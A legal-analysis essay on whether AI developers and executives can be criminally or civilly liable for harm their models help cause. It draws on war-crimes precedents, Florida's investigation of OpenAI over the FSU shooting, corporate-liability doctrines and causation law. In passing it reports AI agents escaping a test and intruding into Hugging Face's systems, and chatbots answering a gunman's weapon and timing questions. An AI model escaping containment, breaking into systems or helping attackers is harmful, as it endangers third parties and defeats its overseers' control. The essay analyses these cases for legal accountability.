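War crimes courts have sometimes convicted suppliers without proof that they wanted the crime to happen. Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that sold Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide with a legitimate use against lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn, for supplying the gas knowing that the SS would use it to kill people.

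The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the prosecution had to prove that someone had used Zyklon B to kill Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused had known what it was for. A former employee testified that he had seen a report in which Tesch described recommending the gas to army officers as a way of killing Jews. The prosecution had no such direct evidence against Weinbacher, so it asked the court to infer his knowledge from his position, since he ran the business whenever Tesch was travelling. The court sentenced both men to death.

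The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had told it that knowledge could not make Drosihn guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries. An engineer at an AI company who learns that a military customer is committing atrocities, but has no say over the contract, would have a similar defence.

The Rome Statute sets a stricter test for the supplier's state of mind. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A supplier who knew about the crime but cared only about the money could therefore be guilty under the British court's test but not before the ICC. Some scholars read the clause less strictly and consider it enough to help deliberately while knowing what the help is for. Article 25(3)(d) also covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. That might apply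 to executives who keep supplying a militia after learning of its crimes.

The Yugoslavia tribunal generally required only that the accused knew they were assisting a crime and that their help had a substantial effect on it, but its judges disagreed about general-purpose help. In 2013 one panel acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, because he had not specifically directed his support for Bosnian Serb forces towards their crimes. Less than a year later, another panel ruled that specific direction was not required. The disagreement matters for AI because an army might use the same model for logistics, translation and choosing targets.

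### Florida's criminal investigation

Attorney General James Uthmeier announced the investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said that Ikner had asked what type of gun to use, what ammunition went with it, and when to go to campus to encounter more people. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources.

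Under Florida Statutes' *Principal in first degree*, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime can face the same punishment as the person who commits it. The state's standard jury instruction, quoted by an appeals court in *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes, v. State of Florida*, requires jurors to find that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". They must also find that the defendant did or said something that was intended to help or encourage the offender and actually did so.

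Prosecutors might be able to prove that ChatGPT's answers helped the shooter. Intent would be much harder to prove, because somebody at OpenAI would have to have wanted the shooting to happen, and nothing Uthmeier has announced suggests that anyone did. An employee who should have realised that the chatbot would answer such questions does not meet the test, and neither does one who knew that it sometimes did.

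Uthmeier has argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. But his comparison leaves out the hardest part of the case, which is proving intent. A human adviser hears the questions and chooses the answers, so a jury can infer the adviser's intent from the advice. In Ikner's case the model produced the words, and the people whose intentions matter in law were not in the conversation. They had trained the model and released it to the public without knowing what Ikner would ask. Even a human adviser might be innocent, since gun shop clerks answer questions about guns and ammunition every day.

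The subpoena suggests that prosecutors are also interested in what OpenAI failed to do. In it, the Florida Attorney General's Office asks for the company's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as charts of senior managers and the names of employees working on ChatGPT. These records could show that OpenAI ignored its own rules, and who was in charge at the time. They are less likely to show that anyone meant to help a gunman, so they would probably be more useful in a negligence case.

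Uthmeier has acknowledged that the investigation is entering "uncharted territory", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June. Rohrer (2026) reported in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* that the investigation was still under way on 8 September. Three weeks later, Rohrer (2026) still described criminal charges only as possible in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

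### The same answer with and without a warning

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot when a campus building is busiest, the chatbot answers, and the user later carries out a shooting there. Consider two versions of this case, in which the chatbot gives the same answer and it helps the shooter equally. In the first, the user is anonymous and nobody at the company has noticed the account. In the second, staff have already read messages in which the user describes the planned attack, and a manager has decided to leave the account open.

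| Test | Anonymous user | After staff have read the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's law on principals | Not met, because nobody intended the crime | Met only if a jury infers that the manager wanted the attack to happen |
| American civil aiding and abetting, following *Taamneh* | Not met | Arguable, because the knowledge is specific and the help is closely connected to the attack |
| Knowledge test from Tesch's trial, if the attack were an international crime | Not met | Probably met, if the manager believed the plan was real |
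| Article 25(3)(c), on the same assumption | Not met | Probably not met, if "purpose" means wanting to further the crime |
| Breach of a duty of care in negligence | Possible, if a reasonable company would have detected the danger | Likely |

Much depends on why the manager left the account open. If the manager thought the messages were fiction, the manager did not know of a crime, however foolish that judgment was. A manager who believed the threat but did not want to lose a subscriber knew of the plan without wanting the attack to succeed. That could be enough under the test used for Tesch, but Florida's instruction requires more. The company's lawyers would also cite *Cox* and argue that the user received the same service as everyone else. Prosecutors would have a better reply if the manager had loosened the chatbot's safeguards for that user, which would look more like the special treatment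 in *Direct Sales*.

The order of events matters too. If the chatbot answers on Monday and staff first read the plans on Tuesday, the staff did not knowingly help on Monday. Failing to call the police on Tuesday may be negligent, but it is an omission.

This could be a serious problem for the Tumbler Ridge families' claim of aiding and abetting. OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's first account after its staff read her messages, so any knowing help would probably have had to come through her second account. The families would need evidence that someone at the company recognised her or deliberately avoided finding out who she was.

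## Corporate criminal law and the liability of executives

An aiding and abetting charge usually requires that one person at the company both knew of the crime and helped with it. A prosecutor might therefore prefer to charge the company itself, since its employees may together know things that none of them knows alone. But a company has no mind, so courts and legislatures have to decide whose acts and thoughts count as the company's.

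### Adding together what employees knew

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. This applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for a purchasing agent's threat to stop buying from a supplier, although his manager had told him not to threaten suppliers. Many states have narrower rules, under which a company's guilt depends mainly on the acts of its managers.

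Some courts also add together what different employees knew. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England, made 31 large cash withdrawals, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece. The bank had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rules and another knew the rest, the bank knew all of them. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction in 1987. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a prosecutor can prove a wilful violation through this collective knowledge or through the company's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal obligations.

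Suppose a reviewer at an AI company knows that a banned user was planning violence, and someone in the billing department knows that the credit card from that user's old account was just used to pay for a new one. Neither employee knows that a dangerous person has come back, but under the Bank of New England rule the company might be treated as knowing it.

Pooling employees' knowledge would be of limited use to a prosecutor. The bank had a legal duty to file reports, and failing to file them was the crime. If an AI company has no duty to report a dangerous user, pooled knowledge does not make its silence an offence. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove an intention to kill by combining the thoughts of several people who each had no such intention. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to allow pooling in a civil fraud case against SAIC, a government contractor, partly because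 it would have let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining facts that employees had known innocently. The judges thought this came close to holding the company liable for constructive knowledge under a statute that required more.

### Senior managers in England

English law used to hold a company guilty of most serious crimes only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed them, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains. In practice that meant directors and a few other senior people. In 1971 the House of Lords held that a Tesco supermarket manager was too junior to count, so Tesco was not guilty when his shop charged more for washing powder than its poster advertised.

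Parliament relaxed this test for economic crimes in December 2023, making a company guilty if a senior manager committed the offence. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act has applied the same approach to every offence since 29 June 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), whether someone is a senior manager depends on their actual influence over decisions, whatever their job title. The manager must have been acting within their actual or apparent authority, but, according to an analysis on Mondaq, prosecutors do not have to show that the organisation authorised the crime or knew about it. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, warns companies that good compliance procedures are no defence.

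The head of a safety team at an AI company could well be a senior manager under this test. If she knowingly helped a militia choose civilian targets, the company would also be guilty. But if she reads a user's violent messages and decides not to call the police, she has usually committed no crime, so there is no offence to attribute to the company under section 250.

Ordinary corporate liability therefore often does not cover downstream misuse in both countries. The person with the guilty mind is a customer, whose crimes are not attributed to the company. The employees who trained and released the model may have been careless, but most serious crimes require more than carelessness.

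The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 is an important exception in Britain. It makes a company guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no individual manager has to be guilty of a crime. This test is quite close to Robinson's version of "should have known", which also requires gross negligence. But a prosecutor would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger killed by one of its users, a point OpenAI is contesting in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

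### The president of a supermarket chain

The responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law resembles command responsibility more closely, because it lets courts convict people in charge for failing to prevent a violation.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, the president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments broke the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943. The justices held that the statute did not require awareness of wrongdoing and that it put the risk on otherwise innocent people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

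The U.S. Supreme Court considered this rule again in *United States v. Park* (1975), which involved a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. It found similar conditions in Baltimore late in 1971 and wrote to him again. When inspectors returned in March 1972, they found some improvement but also more contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He said that he had given responsibility for sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

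The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the statute requires responsible managers to look for violations and correct them and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges refused to hold military commanders to a comparable duty to find out about violations, so American law is stricter with managers in this respect than the tribunal was with commanders.

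Park argued that he had delegated the work, but the letter about Philadelphia badly damaged that defence. Mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, so the letter gave him reason to doubt his system before the inspectors reached Baltimore. An AI executive whose staff had already failed to notice agents escaping from one test would have similar trouble arguing that it was reasonable to rely on them for the next one.

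But Burger limited executives' liability to violations they had the authority to prevent or correct. An officer can raise the defence of having been "powerless" to do so and has to produce some evidence of this, but the prosecutor must still prove the officer's power beyond reasonable doubt. Burger added in a footnote that a president who cannot fully control daily conditions in 874 shops may still be able to deal with elementary sanitation in 16 warehouses. Similarly, the head of an AI company cannot supervise a billion users, but can usually make sure that somebody reads the most alarming flags.

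Courts mainly apply the doctrine to public welfare statutes, which regulate things like food, drugs and pollution that can harm many people who cannot protect themselves. The penalties are mostly minor. When Park was tried, a first offence carried at most a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. But judges occasionally jail executives. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, each received three months, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

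Food and drug law does not generally cover chatbots, so a legislature would first have to pass a similar statute for AI. The violation would also have to be the company's own, as Acme's was. If a customer had used flour from Acme to poison a relative, Park would not have been guilty. A statute based on his case could punish an executive whose company released a model without the legally required testing, but it would not make that executive responsible for a murder committed by a user.

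### The British offence of failing to prevent fraud

An organisation commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone associated with it commits a crime, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent that crime. Britain introduced the first such offence, for bribery, in 2010 and another, for helping people to evade tax, in 2017. Latham & Watkins' *Comparison of UK "Failure to Prevent" Offences* (2024) compares them with the newest one, which covers fraud and applies only to large organisations, unlike the other two.

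The offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies only to large organisations, which are those that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The prosecution must prove that a person associated with the organisation committed a fraud and intended to benefit the organisation, or someone to whom that person was providing services on its behalf. It doesn't have to prove that any director knew of the fraud. The organisation's only defence is to prove that it had reasonable prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none. The only penalty is a fine, and the offence does not apply to individual managers.

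Benefiting the company need not be the main motive. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), gives the example of a salesperson who misleads customers to earn commission. He is mainly trying to enrich himself, but his commission depends on increasing the company's sales, so a court can infer that he also meant to benefit the company.

A person is associated with an organisation if they are its employee, agent or subsidiary, or if they perform services "for or on behalf of" it. The Home Office explains that people who provide services to the organisation, such as its outside lawyers, do not count. Customers fit the definition even less, because they receive a service. The intended-benefit requirement also excludes a typical fraudster who uses a chatbot to write letters to pensioners, because although he pays the developer a subscription, he intends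 the fraud to benefit himself.

Most deployers would probably fall outside the offence too. According to the Home Office, a franchisee is not normally associated with the franchisor, because their only connection is a contract and the franchisee is working for itself. A bank that builds a developer's model into its customer service is in much the same position. A reseller that signs up customers in the developer's name might count as associated with the developer.

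A developer's own AI agents do not count as agents under the statute, because it requires a person to commit a fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty. If an AI sales agent misled customers, a prosecutor would still have to find a human who intended it to mislead them.

The definition of an associated person therefore serves a similar purpose to the hierarchy requirement in command responsibility, because it identifies people whose conduct the organisation can fairly be expected to manage. If a legislature added users to the definition, the rule would also cover phone companies, which is the same problem that dropping the hierarchy requirement would create.

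### Slabe's proposed offence

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who has advised Australian governments, suggests a way round this difficulty. In Tech Policy Press in August 2026, he proposed a new offence based on section 199, with an AI system in place of the associated person. He was responding to the intrusion into Hugging Face, which chose to work with OpenAI rather than sue. He argues that no existing crime squarely covers what happened, although a human who did the same things would have committed several.

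A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by the statute, and that the defendant company developed the system and deployed it, either by using it internally or by releasing it to the public. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from "causing or materially assisting or encouraging such harm".

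Those last words could cover downstream misuse. If a chatbot gave real help to a gunman, the prosecutor could argue that it had materially assisted the killing, and the company would have to defend its safeguards. It would not matter that nobody at the company wanted anyone to die, whereas under existing law that lack of intent is the main obstacle to Florida's investigation of OpenAI. But the offence depends on what the system did. If a chatbot refused every request and a manager then ignored the investigators' advice to call the police, the offence would not cover the manager's silence.

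The harm threshold is harder to settle than Slabe suggests. He gives no figure, and he accepts that the damage at Hugging Face was contained. A threshold high enough to justify a criminal trial might therefore exclude the incident he wants the law to cover, while one low enough to include it would also expose developers to prosecution over many minor losses.

#### Why Slabe rejects strict liability

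Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases and would accept it for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, but he opposes it for a serious crime. The Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. He also thinks convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Finally, he worries about discouraging valuable work. He argues that deterring some transport of nuclear waste does society little harm, but AI has far more beneficial uses.

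*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, defends the stricter rule, under which whoever deploys a model would be criminally and civilly liable as if the company had done whatever the model did. One commenter replied that if his dog bites someone, he should pay for the stitches, but it would be "frankly deranged" for the law to treat him as if he had intentionally bitten the victim. That seems right for a careful owner but less convincing for one who trained the dog to bite. Slabe's offence could convict the second owner even without the stricter rule, because he could not show that he had taken reasonable precautions.

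Another commenter made a better argument for strict liability, sharing Ramakrishnan's worry that fault-based rules discourage companies from looking for risks. Slabe's reversed burden of proof partly addresses this worry, because a company that never tested its model would have little evidence for its defence. The Home Office similarly warns in the context of fraud that it will rarely be reasonable for a company not to have carried out even a risk assessment.

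It is less clear what a criminal offence would add to civil law. Slabe says a conviction publicly condemns the company, and that a judge can order it to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision. But California is already asking a civil court to order OpenAI to change its practices. The main difference would be public condemnation, which matters when the victim has settled privately or has commercial reasons not to complain.

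### Comparison with command responsibility

The table compares command responsibility, as the Rome Statute defines it, with the two existing rules and Slabe's proposal.

| Rule | Who or what the defendant must control | What the defendant must know | Who has to prove it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Subordinates who commit an international crime | Military commanders knew or should have known; civilians knew or consciously disregarded clear information | The prosecutor, on every point | The superior took all necessary and reasonable measures |
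| *Park* | The part of the business where the violation happened | Nothing | The prosecutor, including the officer's power to prevent it | The officer was powerless |
| Failure to prevent fraud | No separate control test, but the fraudster must be an associated person | Nothing | The prosecutor proves the fraud, the association and the intended benefit; the organisation proves its defence | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none |
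| Slabe's proposal | An AI system that the company developed and deployed | Nothing | The prosecutor proves the harm and the link to the system; the company proves its defence | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |

Of these rules, only command responsibility requires a prosecutor to prove what the defendant knew or should have known. Under the others, liability depends on the defendant's power or precautions. Knowledge can still affect the result, as it did in Park's case, because a warning makes it harder to argue that the precautions were good enough.

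Command responsibility and *Park* punish individuals, while the fraud offence and Slabe's proposal punish organisations. A fine may matter little to a very rich developer, so a legislature might want to punish its executives too. Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, under which company officers can be imprisoned for up to 25 years if negligence causes a worker's death. For AI, the most defensible rule would probably make a company criminally liable for its poor precautions, but an executive only if the prosecutor could prove that the executive had the power to improve those precautions and was grossly negligent in not doing so.

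### Florida's plan for criminal penalties

Florida may legislate before anyone takes up Slabe's idea. On 8 September 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a plan to penalise companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. A convicted company could face fines, outside monitors and suspension of its activities in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The legislature is unlikely to consider the plan before its regular session begins in March.

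Liability could extend to any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system, including one with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Practical control is control over a product, so it is a much easier test to meet than effective control. Covering distributors would widen the law considerably, because a platform such as Hugging Face, which lets people download other companies' models, might be liable for a model it had not built and could not alter.

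The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not publish a bill or specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. If prosecutors had to prove that an executive intended the crime, the law would add little to Florida's existing rule on accomplices. Without any such requirement, the law would be harsher than Slabe's offence unless it also gave careful companies a defence.

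Uthmeier argues that when a product participates in a crime, "the company that built it is not a bystander". He is right if the product did something that a reasonable design would have prevented. But his office's examples include a suspect who allegedly asked ChatGPT whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. A novelist or a worried tenant might ask the same question, so answering it does not by itself show that the company did anything wrong.

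According to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026), criminal investigators are examining what OpenAI executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and what they intended by certain designs. Prosecutors need that evidence under current law, but the proposed offence might make some of it unnecessary.

### Objections to a new offence

People should be able to tell in advance what the criminal law forbids. In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court declined to define which employees had a responsible relation to a violation, and left the matter largely to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *Park*, objected that the trial judge had in effect told the jury to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. Stewart accepted that executives could be criminally liable for negligence, but thought the judge had to tell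 jurors what the standard was.

The problem would be worse for AI, because experts disagree about how well a chatbot should resist a user who spends weeks trying to get round its safeguards, while everyone knows that a food warehouse should not have rats. The British fraud law reduces the uncertainty by requiring the government to publish guidance on prevention procedures, and companies had ten months after its publication before the offence took effect. An AI offence would need a similar arrangement, with the guidance revised often.

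Putting the burden of proof on the defendant raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a defendant prove a defence that reduced murder to manslaughter, but the prosecution had already proved an intentional killing. Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecution would have to prove only that a company released a model, which is lawful, and that serious harm followed. The company would have to disprove almost everything that makes its conduct blameworthy. The British offence is easier to justify because the prosecution must first prove a fraud.

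Slabe argues for reversing the burden of proof because the company has the evidence. That is a good reason to make the company explain its precautions, but the rule in *Park* achieves much of this without reversing the burden. The law could require the company to produce evidence of its precautions, and then require the prosecutor to prove that they were inadequate. Convictions would be harder to obtain than under a reversed burden, but a court would be less likely to strike the law down.

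A defence based on procedures may also encourage companies to collect documents instead of preventing harm. The LessWrong post criticises fault-based rules in general for rewarding "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". The Home Office tries to avoid this by refusing to treat its guidance as a safe harbour, so a company that follows every suggestion can still be convicted if it ignored a risk particular to its business. For AI, a court could go further and ask for evidence that the precautions worked, since a developer can test its safeguards far more often than a bank can test whether its staff are honest.

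The harm to useful work is harder to avoid. Even a careful developer with a billion users must expect some serious misuse, so under Slabe's offence it would always have to rely on the defence. It might respond by making its model refuse lawful questions about medicines, guns or computer security. Large companies could afford the lawyers and records needed for the defence, but a university laboratory might not. The fraud offence exempts smaller organisations, which makes sense when the danger grows roughly with the number of employees. This makes less sense for AI, because a small team can release a dangerous model. An exemption based on the model's capabilities would be better.

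## Proving that the failure made a difference

A company that carelessly missed a chance to prevent a crime can still argue that acting would have changed nothing. If OpenAI had called the police in June 2025, the police might have done little, and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge might have happened anyway. Whether this argument is a defence depends on the rule the claimant or prosecutor relies on. Negligence nearly always requires proof that the failure caused the harm, but judges disagree about whether command responsibility does.

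### The judges' dispute in Bemba's case

Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds superiors responsible for crimes that subordinates commit "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute did not contain that phrase, and its judges did not require prosecutors to prove causation. The trial judges in Čelebići found no support for such a requirement in earlier cases or treaties.

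The ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba thought the words "as a result of" required a causal link, but a weak one. They rejected a "but for" test, under which prosecutors would have to prove that the crimes would not have happened if he had done his duty, because nobody can know for certain what a commander's action would have achieved. They held that prosecutors only had to prove that his failure to act increased the risk of the crimes.

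The trial judges found that Bemba's troops would not have committed the crimes, or not in the same circumstances, if he had exercised proper control. They said this was more than the law required, but did not say what the law did require. Two of the three gave their own answers. Steiner (2016), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*, required a "high probability" that proper control would have prevented the crime, and did not think a slight increase in risk should be enough. Ozaki (2016), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki*, required a link that was more than theoretical and limited a commander's liability to reasonably foreseeable results. She added that the equally authoritative French and Chinese texts of the treaty seem to use the phrase rendered in English as "as a result of" to explain why the commander is responsible, without saying that the failure caused the crimes.

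On appeal, Judges Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison rejected a causation requirement altogether, in an opinion published by the International Criminal Court (2018). They argued that a commander who fails to report a crime after it has happened cannot have caused it, yet Article 28 punishes that failure too. They also argued that a commander's inaction cannot increase the risk of a crime, because it leaves that risk unchanged.

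*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* replied that it would be wrong to hold commanders responsible for crimes to which they had no connection. It accepted that a failure to punish cannot cause a past crime, but said it can cause later ones. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison thought this would be very hard to prove, because prosecutors would have to show that the later offenders knew the commander had left the earlier crime unpunished and were influenced by it. The appeal did not settle the question.

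Van den Wyngaert and Morrison's argument about risk depends on what the commander's inaction is compared with. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer leaves her in no more danger than she would face on a beach without a lifeguard, but in much more danger than if he did his job. The second comparison is the right one for someone who already has a duty to act. Their argument about punishment is stronger, since a company that reports a user only after an attack has not caused that attack by its delay. But the dissenters' reply works better for AI models than for armies. If a developer discovers that its agents break into other people's systems and does not correct them, the agents may well do it again, and nobody has to prove that later agents knew that earlier ones had gone unpunished.

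*Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji*, written by the fifth appeals judge, justifies command responsibility by the danger that commanders create when they train, arm and deploy troops. That reasoning fits a developer that trains and deploys AI agents, but it fits much less well when the danger comes from a customer, whom the developer neither trained nor deployed.

### When the user's crime breaks the chain

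In a negligence or product liability case, the claimant normally has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness or the product's defect. Courts make an exception when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, neither can avoid liability by pointing out that the other fire would have destroyed it.

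The claimant also has to answer the objection that the criminal freely chose to commit the crime. Eboe-Osuji borrows an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a man looking after a friend's house leaves the door unlocked and a thief steals the spoons. Although the man did not make the thief steal, people lock doors to keep thieves out, so it would be strange if the theft excused him for leaving this one unlocked. American tort law generally takes the same view when the defendant's conduct was careless because of the likelihood of a crime. For example, a shop that sells a rifle to a drunk man cannot argue that his decision to shoot someone broke the chain of causation.

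OpenAI would therefore have difficulty using the shooter's free choice as a defense if a court decided that the company had a duty to guard against violent users. The same reasoning also limits liability. If a company carelessly let a teenager see sexual content and he later robbed a bank, it would not be liable for the robbery, because the risk of robbery was not what made it careless to let him see the content.

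Criminal courts have reached different results when another person's act contributed to the harm. In *Empress Car* (1998), which Eboe-Osuji discusses at length, the House of Lords upheld a company's conviction for polluting a river, even though an unknown person had opened the tap on its diesel tank. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the same court quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone else, because the other man had freely chosen to inject himself. The results differed mainly because companies were expected to guard against other people's interference under pollution law, while manslaughter law treated an informed adult's decision as his own. A legislature that wanted to punish developers for careless safeguards could state in the statute that a user's crime is no defence.

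Hugging Face would not face these problems if it sued OpenAI. The intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's test, and no human criminal intervened between the two.

### What might have happened at Tumbler Ridge

The families accuse OpenAI of several different failures, and each requires its own account of what would otherwise have happened.

| Alleged failure | What the families need to show | OpenAI's likely answer |
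|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave advice about weapons | Without it, she would have given up, failed or hurt fewer people | She could have found the information elsewhere |
| ChatGPT encouraged her violent thoughts | Without the encouragement, she probably would not have attacked | She already had those thoughts, and ChatGPT usually refused to help |
| OpenAI let her open a second account | An effective ban would have cut her off from help that mattered | She could have used another company's model |
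| OpenAI did not call the police | The police would have acted, and their action would have prevented the attack | The police might have done nothing, or nothing that lasted |

OpenAI claims that Van Rootselaar said she would switch to another AI, and that she then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. This supports its causation defence by suggesting that ChatGPT played little part in the last stage of her planning and that she could have used another AI instead.

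The claim could also help the families. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says that her complaint about the newer models followed a string of "safe-completion" responses, which try to help without giving dangerous details. If safer answers drove her away, safeguards affected what she did, and stronger ones might have done so earlier. The fall in use doesn't show what she had already learned, and a few conversations can matter more than hundreds of others. Saying she would switch does not prove that she did, so her records with other AI companies could be important evidence. When OpenAI banned her in June, she opened another ChatGPT account, which suggests that competitors' models were not as good for her purposes, since the ban gave her an obvious reason to move to one.

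The 90 percent figure has almost no bearing on the failure to call the police, because another chatbot would not have replaced a warning. The families' difficulty here is that three things had to follow a warning. The police would have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to do something, such as removing guns or arranging treatment, and do it well enough to prevent an attack about eight months later. Even if each step had a 70 percent chance of success once the one before it had succeeded, the chance of all three succeeding would be only about 34 percent. In the Tarasoff case, the campus police acted on the psychologist's report but soon let Poddar go, and he later killed Tarasoff.

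Proving that a warning would have made a difference will depend largely on what the police and health services already knew about Van Rootselaar, since a report that might seem vague on its own could have been decisive alongside an existing file. British Columbia's lawsuit also raises the question of what its own services would have done with a warning.

OpenAI has also linked duty and causation in the Florida State University litigation. Law360 reports that OpenAI argued it had no duty to warn "in a way that could have prevented the shooting". If OpenAI could not have known the gunman's plan, it would have had nothing useful to tell the police.

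### The excuse that another model would have helped

Almost any developer could argue that if it had refused a user, that user would have gone to a competitor. If courts always accepted this argument, every developer could avoid liability by pointing to the others.

The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, whom Eboe-Osuji quotes, held that an offender who would have committed the crime without anyone's help was solely responsible for it. But people who did help could not excuse themselves by saying that others would have helped in their place, because those others would have been liable too.

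Grotius was writing about liability for wrongdoing in general, but his distinction suits AI quite well. A developer that carelessly let its model explain how to build a weapon should not escape liability because a rival was equally careless. If the same explanation is in every public library, the developer has a much better defence, because a librarian who provided it would have done nothing wrong. And if a careful competitor's model would also have answered the question, the developer probably was not careless to allow the answer.

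Applied literally, though, the but-for test is not met if the harm would have happened anyway, whether the substitute was innocent or careless. A court that wanted to follow Grotius would have to modify the test, as courts did for the two fires. California's Supreme Court did something similar for asbestos in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). It held that a cancer patient exposed to several companies' products need not prove whose fibres caused the tumour, only that a particular company's product contributed substantially to the risk. A claimant whose attacker had consulted several chatbots could ask for the same treatment, but would first have to show that chatbots contributed to the attack at all.

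Accomplice liability avoids much of this problem. Ozaki cites *State v. Tally*, an 1894 Alabama case in which a judge telegraphed an operator to stop a warning from reaching a man whom the judge's brothers-in-law were hunting and went on to kill. The court held that the judge could be an accomplice even if they would have killed the man anyway, because his help only had to make the killing easier. But the judge wanted them to succeed, and prosecutors would struggle to find that intention at an AI company.

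### Raising the risk from 2 percent to 3 percent

Sometimes a model makes harm more likely without being clearly responsible for any particular case. Suppose that 1,000 people want to commit a serious attack and that each has a 2 percent chance of succeeding without a chatbot's help. On average, 20 succeed. Now suppose that a careless developer's chatbot helps all of them and raises the chance to 3 percent, so that 30 succeed. The help is responsible for 10 of the 30 attacks, or a third:

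(3% − 2%) ÷ 3% = 1/3

If each attack has one victim and nothing distinguishes the cases, each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the help made the difference. That is less than 50 percent, so all 30 lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 10 attacks it brought about. Help has to more than double the risk before a victim can win on statistics alone. If it raised the risk from 2 percent to 5 percent, all 50 victims could win full compensation, although 20 of them would have been harmed anyway.

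Evidence about the individual attacker can change whether a victim is able to prove causation. If the chat logs show that a gunman could not get his weapon to work until the chatbot explained the fault, his victim does not need statistics to prove that the chatbot's help made a difference. This is one reason the Tumbler Ridge conversations matter so much to both sides.

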